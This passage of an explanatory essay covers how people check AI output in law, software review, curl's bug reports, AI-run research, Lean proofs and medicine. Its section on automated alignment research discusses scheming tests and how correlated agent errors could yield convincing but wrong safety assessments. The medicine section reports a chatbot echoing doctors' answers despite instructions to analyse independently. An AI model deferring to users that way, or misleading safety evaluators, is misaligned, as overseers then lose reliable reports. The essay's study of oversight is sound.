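One reading of these cases is that careless lawyers have always existed and now have a new excuse. An article in Above the Law, a legal news site, points out that courts almost never punished misquotation before ChatGPT, and that a junior could always paste in the wrong citation. Some judges still treat the problem this way. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that when a brief to the federal appeals court in Chicago contained hallucinated citations, the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, over a dissent that favoured sanctions. *Cork v Smith* also fits this reading, since one visit to a public website would have prevented what followed. The firm had warned about hallucinations in its AI policy, although the senior associate said she had been unaware of them.

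The other reading is that AI makes the same carelessness more harmful. A careless junior without AI might misread paragraph (5), but would be very unlikely to write a new one in the style of the Insolvency Rules. A passage set out like legislation used to be good evidence that somebody had copied it from the source. Judge Mullen accepted that the supervisors might have expected a qualified solicitor to do this. Their shortcut was bad, but it would have worked much more often ten years ago.

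Suppose a lawyer cites 60 cases in every brief and checks all but six. If one citation in 1,000 is wrong, about one brief in 170 contains an unchecked error. If one in 50 is wrong, about one brief in nine does. These error rates are invented, but they show how unchecked errors can become more common even if the lawyer's habits stay the same. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, thinks that habits also get worse, because lawyers are tempted to skip the slow work of checking when a tool drafts a brief in seconds. Experiments on automation bias make that plausible. The rise in recorded cases can't settle whether habits got worse, because lawyers also used AI more and courts became more alert to it.

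The two readings are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Sanctions target carelessness, which can persist after someone has pointed out an error. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised that it wouldn't happen again and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. The state's supreme court later sanctioned him. Better tools reduce the number of errors a careless lawyer can pass on. If Charlotin is right that better tools explain this year's fall in invented citations, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before, and may be just as likely to miss that a real case they cite doesn't support their argument.

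## Software and research: more output than reviewers can check

The lawyers in those cases could have looked up their citations in an afternoon. Programmers and researchers may not be able to check everything even if they want to, because AI has made producing work much faster while people still read at about the same speed.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

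The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, they estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Some of their other methods gave lower estimates. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

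Because the company also had more developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
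| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with human comments rose from about 39 to about 65, but this was a much smaller share of the total. AI reviewers covered most of the rest, though they can miss many errors, as the Django patches showed.

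### What a flat revert rate shows

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% at the start to 85% at the end. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality, because it would stay high even if reviewers approved changes without reading them. Reverts are better evidence, since they depend on how the code performs in use. If the AI's code had regularly crashed the product, somebody would have had to revert it.

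But developers can only revert errors they notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of changes used to contain a serious error and the team found and reverted 60% of those. Then 3% of changes were reverted and 2% left an error in the program. If the error rate doubled to 10% and the team found only 30% of the errors, the revert rate would still be 3%, but 7% of changes would leave an error in the program. A wrong rounding rule in an invoice program could easily go unnoticed, because the program keeps running and the invoices look normal. Even if the error rate and the share found stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes would leave 3.1 times as many errors.

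Other results in the study could support either reading. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general. Developers may have been using AI to fix old bugs, or fixing new ones it had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which, though they found no sign that developers made an unusual number of fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written changes. They also report that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, which means that developers seldom labelled an undo as AI work, but doesn't show how often they later undid the AI's changes. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain.

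### What programmers think of reviewing AI code

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how review changes by studying what programmers write about it in blogs and on Reddit. They used a language model to sort the statements in a sample of 3,100 documents, then worked out by hand how 26 factors affect one another. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the company study.

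Many programmers describe plausible errors without using the term. AI code is clean and follows the usual conventions, so reviewers read it less closely. One programmer complains that senior colleagues are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Programmers also often complain that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is. A reviewer can normally ask the author what a strange line is for, but if an agent wrote it, she has to work out its purpose herself and then judge whether the line achieves it.

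Agarwal and colleagues also describe a vicious circle. Programmers learn how a program works partly by reviewing changes to it carefully. When they have too much to review and skim, they understand the program less well, and their next reviews get worse. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators, but here the skill that goes unpracticed is checking. This is all opinion, however. Some of the documents come from companies that sell review tools, a language model may have written others, and the researchers call their result a proposed theory that still needs testing.

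Counts from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, don't consistently show human review disappearing. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% for pull requests written by people, the opposite of the trend at the company. But 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who ran the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests were reviewed only by the person who wrote them. Agents' code gets more review than people's if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if he doesn't. A developer who used an agent because he couldn't do the task himself is the novice checker described in the original objection.

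*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from outsiders got approval faster than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research code from 224 organizations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come mostly from a few prolific people. The review rate was lowest, below 30%, for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

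Reviewers may also want AI help most when they are least able to judge it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a Swedish company in which ten developers each reviewed two pull requests with an AI assistant. The developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, especially when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar.

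### The reports that curl receives

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it. Later it started to receive reports that language models had made up. Stenberg (2026) examines one of these in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The supposedly flawed function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session that appears to show the crash is invented. A record of such a session used to be good evidence that someone had made the program crash.

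Stenberg first tried to change how people behaved. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he made them declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026 the project ended the payments. In his announcement, which LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, he complained that the false reports took "a serious mental toll" and were sometimes slow to disprove.

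Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI, and they are typically accurate, though far too long. But there are many more of them. In May, Stenberg counted more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he describes several days with about ten.

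Most of the remaining mistakes misjudge how serious a fault is. *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers 45 findings from an AI scan of curl. The project agreed that five were security flaws. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Because 41 of the 45 findings were real faults, a hurried maintainer would have had good reason to trust that one too.

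Sorting these reports takes people who know curl well. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. At an assumed three hours each, ten reports a day would take 30 hours of expert work. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, about 15 to 16% of reports this spring turned out to be real security flaws.

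The project has therefore changed its rules again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announces that from 26 October people must report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people can help check them. But attackers will also learn about these flaws before they are fixed. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. The project has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones of mixed quality. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents made.

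The case gives some support to the view that better models will solve the problem of plausible errors. Within months, invented reports almost vanished, and many reports now include a short program that triggers the fault, so maintainers can see it happen. But maintainers are busier than before, because they still have to decide what to do about each accurate report.

### Research that the agents finished and the experts rejected

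Reviewers of scientific papers also have more to read than they can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewers are as well prepared as possible. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and powerful computers for experiments. The reviewers were the people who had written the two papers, and they graded the agents' results as if for the conference.

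The agents needed human help with only one engineering problem, a fault in the software that ran them. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. One repeated experiment seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Yet the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One of the agents tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the experiments were correct. A reader can look up an invented reference as easily as an invented court case, but to find this error they have to think about which other signals the agent could have tried.

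An AI reviewer had raised the same objection, and AI reviews found many of the other flaws that the experts considered serious. But the reviews listed these flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed better experiments. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The stricter AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether those reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected anything.

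Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though stronger models have since come out. Each agent used only about $1,000 to $1,200 of its model allowance, plus computing time, while the grading took days of work by people who had already spent months on the question.

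Ordinary reviewers have a few hours and may not know the topic well, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which the conference gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Anyone who can produce papers with little effort can take advantage of this inconsistency. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9^10).

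### Whether errors in AI research are harder to find

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and a leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

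Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks on which people's judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty shows about a system's behaviour in use. They claim that agents' errors on such tasks will be harder to find than those of human researchers, and they give five reasons.

The first is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. The reinforcement learning experiment described earlier seemed to show this, but critics reported bugs in it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

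Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called scheming_test.py, and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to check file names. However, a strange mistake isn't always harder to catch than a familiar one, because people are bad at finding errors they would have made themselves. In *DeepFact*, the students' errors had almost no correlation with the AI fact-checker's. Reviewers can also add file names to a checklist once somebody has noticed the problem.

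The argument about volume has better support. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more when they have to check a lot of AI work quickly. At the software company, human review became less frequent and less thorough as the amount of work grew, although nobody measured how many more errors got through.

Agents with the same training may also make the same errors. Suppose a reader thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, the odds are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance of scheming. The high correlations between leading models make this a reasonable worry, though they were measured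 on models judging short responses.

The last reason, that future agents may use arguments too hard for any person to follow, is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

The evidence on the overall claim is mixed. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment didn't mislead the experts who graded them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. But the PhD students in *DeepFact* accepted many false claims in reports on their own fields. Neither study tests the claim directly, because neither compares AI errors with human ones. A direct test would give the same reviewers similar papers by agents and by people, with equally important errors, and count how many they find in each group. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in papers and another team searches for them with AI help.

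Their argument is also stronger for alignment than for most other research. A false result usually causes trouble when somebody tries to build on it, and other researchers then correct it. The first sign of an error in a safety assessment could be a dangerous system already in use.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is different because a computer can check a proof if it is written in a language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many of them with Lean proofs. Without a computer check, somebody would have to read each argument line by line, and Bowkis and colleagues note that language models have written compelling proofs that were false.

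In Lean, an author writes a formal statement of the theorem and a formal proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the accompanying explanation is, or on whether a person or a model wrote it. If the kernel accepts the complete proof, the statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a fault. An author could add an unjustified axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

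The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproven for more than 250 years, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Somebody might write it in Lean as "for every even number n greater than 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n." This looks right but is trivial to prove. Choosing p = 4 and q = 4 works for every n, because they aren't prime and, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel would accept this proof even though it proves nothing about primes. The correct version requires that p and q are both prime *and* that p + q = n.

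A plausible error can therefore survive in the statement even when the proof is perfect. Finding it takes someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language, but they need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. These may take up a few lines, while the proof may run to thousands. There is more to check when a theorem depends on many new definitions, since each could contain a mistake like the one above. If a manuscript has no formal proof, the reviewer has to check the whole argument.

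Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. Mathematicians who receive hundreds of correct results will have to decide that themselves, as curl's maintainers have to decide which real bugs matter.

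## Which ways of checking work

A computer can check a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, but it can't check a lease, a diagnosis or a market report that way. People still do most of the checking. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), studied 86 AI systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. How much human evaluation achieves depends on what the person does, and on whether checking takes less effort than doing the task.

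### When a check is easier than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

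In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when the route was highlighted. The researchers attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task. The route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but solving a large maze takes much longer than tracing a route.

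Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size, probably because they are tedious to follow. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In these mazes, a wrong explanation always contained a fault that anyone could see, but a language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may not. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong,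 presumably because they could compare the explanation with what they knew.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists scored 7.2 percentage points higher when GPT-4's diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came alone. But GPT-4's diagnoses were also correct more often in the step-by-step format (80% against 75%), so better advice may account for much of the gain.

### Answering before the AI does

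A checker can work out an answer first and then compare it with the AI's. Any difference shows where to look, even if nothing in the AI's answer seems wrong. This method misses errors that both make, requires someone who can do the task, and uses up much of the time the AI would have saved.

Researchers call these rules cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Earlier experiments found that forcing functions reduce overreliance, but that the most effective ones often frustrate people. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing functions also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants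 in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The evidence from doctors is mixed. In the *Nature Medicine* study, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customized GPT-4 before or after answering. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

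These results are compatible. The AI in the second trial scored at least as high on its own as either group, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors used good advice. Deferring to the AI helps in such a trial but does harm when the AI is wrong. Answering first also didn't fully protect the dermatologists described earlier, who gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI's answer contradicted.

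Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors answered first and pasted their answers into the chat, the AI tended to repeat them, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Anyone who answers first can avoid this by keeping the answer out of the chat until the AI has given its own.

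Nobody can write out their own answer first when the output is a 40-page report, but a reader could still note beforehand roughly how large the main figures should be and which points the report must cover. This is advice that the trials above did not test.

### Opening the source

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) asks her chemistry students to check both whether a source exists and whether it supports the exact claim. One of her exercises is about carrageenan, an additive in a protein shake. A chatbot might say that carrageenan is harmful and cite a real study that doesn't support the claim, because the study is about poligeenan, a related but different substance.

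Her students ask the chatbot to confirm its own citations, then look up every one in a medical database or on the publisher's site. They also find two papers on their own and record what each measured and its limitations. Independent searching matters because students can't discover which sources the AI left out by opening the ones it cited. Opening those sources also won't reveal errors in the sources themselves or in claims that have no source.

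Even with the passages in front of them, the dermatologists often misjudged whether a source supported the claim. The method hardly needs testing for the first question, but its usefulness for the second is limited by the reader's understanding of the source.

Few people ask either question. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. These were the highest rates of any chatbot in the study, yet people were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that links can even increase reliance if people take them as a sign of credibility and don't open them.

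### Tests written from the request

Suppose a program splits a £100 restaurant bill between three people and returns £33.33 each. It runs without crashing and the answer looks right, but the shares add up to only £99.99. Anyone who wrote down beforehand that the shares must add up to the bill would catch the error. They would need to know what the program is for, but not how to program.

Tests of this kind are useful because they are based on the request, not the output. If the AI reads its own program and writes tests to match, the tests may contain the same mistake. A test based on a written specification caught the bond-market bug that Claude missed in five reviews. A Lean proof is the extreme case of checking against a specification. But no test catches what the specification leaves out, as the Django patches showed, and somebody has to spend time writing the specification.

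People don't write such tests by instinct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks, the equivalent of seeing that the bill-splitter runs. Others didn't produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or saw it and misread it.

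In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Planting known errors

An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into their normal work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends this where real errors are too rare to provide enough test cases. The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

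They combine the two results in a standard measure of how well somebody tells errors from correct work:

d′ = z(share of errors rejected) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 5% becomes −1.645, 40% becomes −0.253, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90% of the planted errors but also 40% of the correct outputs. Her d′ is 1.282 + 0.253, or about 1.5. A second reviewer rejects only 50% of the errors but just 5% of the correct outputs, so his d′ is 0 + 1.645, or about 1.6. The first reviewer looks much better if the test counts only errors, but the second is slightly better at telling errors from correct outputs. With the same skill, he would catch about 79% of the errors if he were suspicious enough to reject 20% of the correct outputs.

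Small tests can't distinguish reviewers whose scores are this close. With 100 errors and 100 correct outputs, the second reviewer's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is larger than the difference between the two reviewers. Tests with planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A reviewer may be good at finding altered figures but bad at noticing that a contract lacks a clause.

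The main drawback is the preparation, since an expert has to confirm that the correct cases really are correct. Researchers have successfully used planted errors to measure people, as in the *DeepFact* study. Gan and Gan propose a scheme for using them at work but haven't tested whether it makes reviewers more careful.

### Choosing what to check

When an organization has more work than it can review, it can check the riskiest part. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors and the staff have time to check 200. A random 200 would contain about 10 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% would find about six. If a risk score puts 30 of the errors among the 200 outputs it ranks highest, the same reviewer would find about 18.

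How much this helps depends on how well the score picks out errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

A risk score can easily miss plausible errors, so it makes sense to rank outputs by both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The staff should also check a random sample of the outputs that the score calls safe. If they check 100 of these thoroughly and find no errors, the error rate among them could still be as high as 3%, since a 3% rate would produce a clean sample about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Across the 800 outputs in the example, a 3% rate would mean 24 errors.

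Choosing what to check also doesn't make anyone better at checking it, as the experiment with a model's low-confidence answers showed.

### Nudges and warnings

A nudge is meant to make people more careful at the right moment without forcing them to do anything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June 2026. All 72 doctors had taken a course on language models, which lasted at least ten hours according to the trial's registry entry. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

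The trial gave doctors in the treatment group two cues. The general cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was specific to each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families each rated the recommendation, and doctors saw the average. Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

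The trial's abstract reports only this combined result, which is hard to interpret without separate results for right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference where ChatGPT was right, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. If it made doctors doubt good advice and do 5 points worse on those cases, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. Much of the combined gain may instead have come from green lights that encouraged doctors to accept sound advice.

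The lights remind the doctor to be careful and also give a second AI opinion, and the trial doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other leading models are more likely to make it too, so the light may be green despite the error. The result is encouraging, but a trial with natural errors could easily find a smaller effect.

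There is less evidence that ordinary warnings work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding disclaimers and extra clicks, and removing the typing indicators that make a chatbot seem human. These changes are easy to make, but a disclaimer under every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and at most makes them more suspicious of both.

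### What checking costs

An example with invented figures, all in minutes, shows when a check is worth its cost. Doing a task by hand takes 60 minutes, and there is a 2% chance of an error that costs 600, so the expected cost is 60 + 0.02 × 600 = 72. With AI, it takes 5 minutes to ask and 20 to check. The AI is wrong 10% of the time. A caught error takes 30 minutes to fix and a missed one costs 600. If the checker catches a share *c* of the errors, the expected cost is

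5 + 20 + 0.1 × (30c + 600(1 − c)) = 85 − 57c

The second column of results shows what happens if a missed error costs ten times as much.

| Method | Missed error costs 600 | Missed error costs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 72 | 180 |
| AI, checker catches 60% | 50.8 | 266.8 |
| AI, checker catches 20% | 73.6 | 505.6 |
| AI, no check | 65 | 605 |

With the original figures, the good checker saves about 21 minutes per task compared with working by hand, while the poor one loses a minute or two. Using AI and checking its work takes as long as working by hand when the checker catches about 23% of the errors. The 20-minute check is worthwhile only for someone who catches at least 35% of the errors, so the poor checker would do even better to skip it.

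The result depends mainly on the catch rate, the AI's error rate and the time lost to a missed error. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, accepting its answers unchecked would take 17 minutes in total, and even the good checker would waste time by reviewing them. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, working by hand takes the least time, because two errors in 100 get through, compared with four when the good checker reviews the AI. The time spent asking the AI or fixing a caught error hardly matters. Doubling the 30-minute fix adds less than two minutes to the good checker's total.

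The example leaves out false alarms and assumes that the person can do the task by hand. It also assumes that whoever saves the time bears the loss from errors. Suppose a firm bears only 30% of the loss from a missed error and its client bears the rest. The firm then loses 23 minutes per task if it skips the check and 34 if it does a good check, so it gains by skipping, even though the check would save the firm and client 14 minutes in total. Gan and Gan find the same incentive in their model, where an organization that bears 30% of the harm keeps much less human skill in reserve.

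### Training people who can check

Most of these methods require the checker to know something before looking at the AI's work, such as a rough answer or a requirement. Checkers acquire that knowledge by doing some of the work unaided. In Lavinda's laboratory exercises, students must reach the correct answer through chemistry they can justify independently, including a calculation by hand. The example of the programmers who fixed their own errors suggests that checkers also need to practise finding out why something went wrong.

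In her exercises, students give a chatbot a set of laboratory results that the instructor has verified, and then a copy with one fact deliberately changed. They first ask for a routine evaluation, then mention that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally request a line-by-line audit. The verified set tests whether the chatbot also invents faults in correct work.

In Lavinda's demonstration in July 2026, the free version of ChatGPT caught three of five planted errors at the first request and the other two after the vague challenge. In one of those two, it identified that the scale of the experiment was wrong but kept a false conclusion about which ingredient would run out first. A student could learn from this that spotting an error and repairing it are different skills, but Lavinda has not yet tested the effect on students.

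In *The Moment a Student Realizes AI Is Wrong*, Hypothesis, a company that sells software for annotating texts in class, similarly advises teachers to hand out AI-written passages with deliberate errors. It predicts that students will come to check automatically, but cites no trial to support this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with diagnostic practice using a chatbot. However, Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts.

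There is better evidence that practice maintains skill, though it comes from aviation and medicine, not from studies of people catching a machine's plausible errors. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total experience did. They also cite medical research in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did.

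Some regulators already require practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest that employers adopt similar rules for people who check AI work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum.

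They also explain why an employer can't wait until the AI fails before retraining reviewers. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and retraining helps only from the fourth month. To keep their skill at 1 or above until then, they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. In their simulation, the organization with the best automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because the organization had stopped paying for practice. These results come from a model with assumed figures, not from measurements.

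The simplest arrangement for junior staff is to set aside some real work for them to do by hand. Using the time figures above, doing every tenth task by hand would add about 4% to the total time of somebody who catches 60% of errors. They would break even if their catch rate would otherwise fall to about 56%. The added time would be greater for a junior, who would take longer than 60 minutes per task and need a senior colleague's time as well. The benefit would also be hard to measure, because a test with 100 planted errors is too small to detect a difference of four percentage points.
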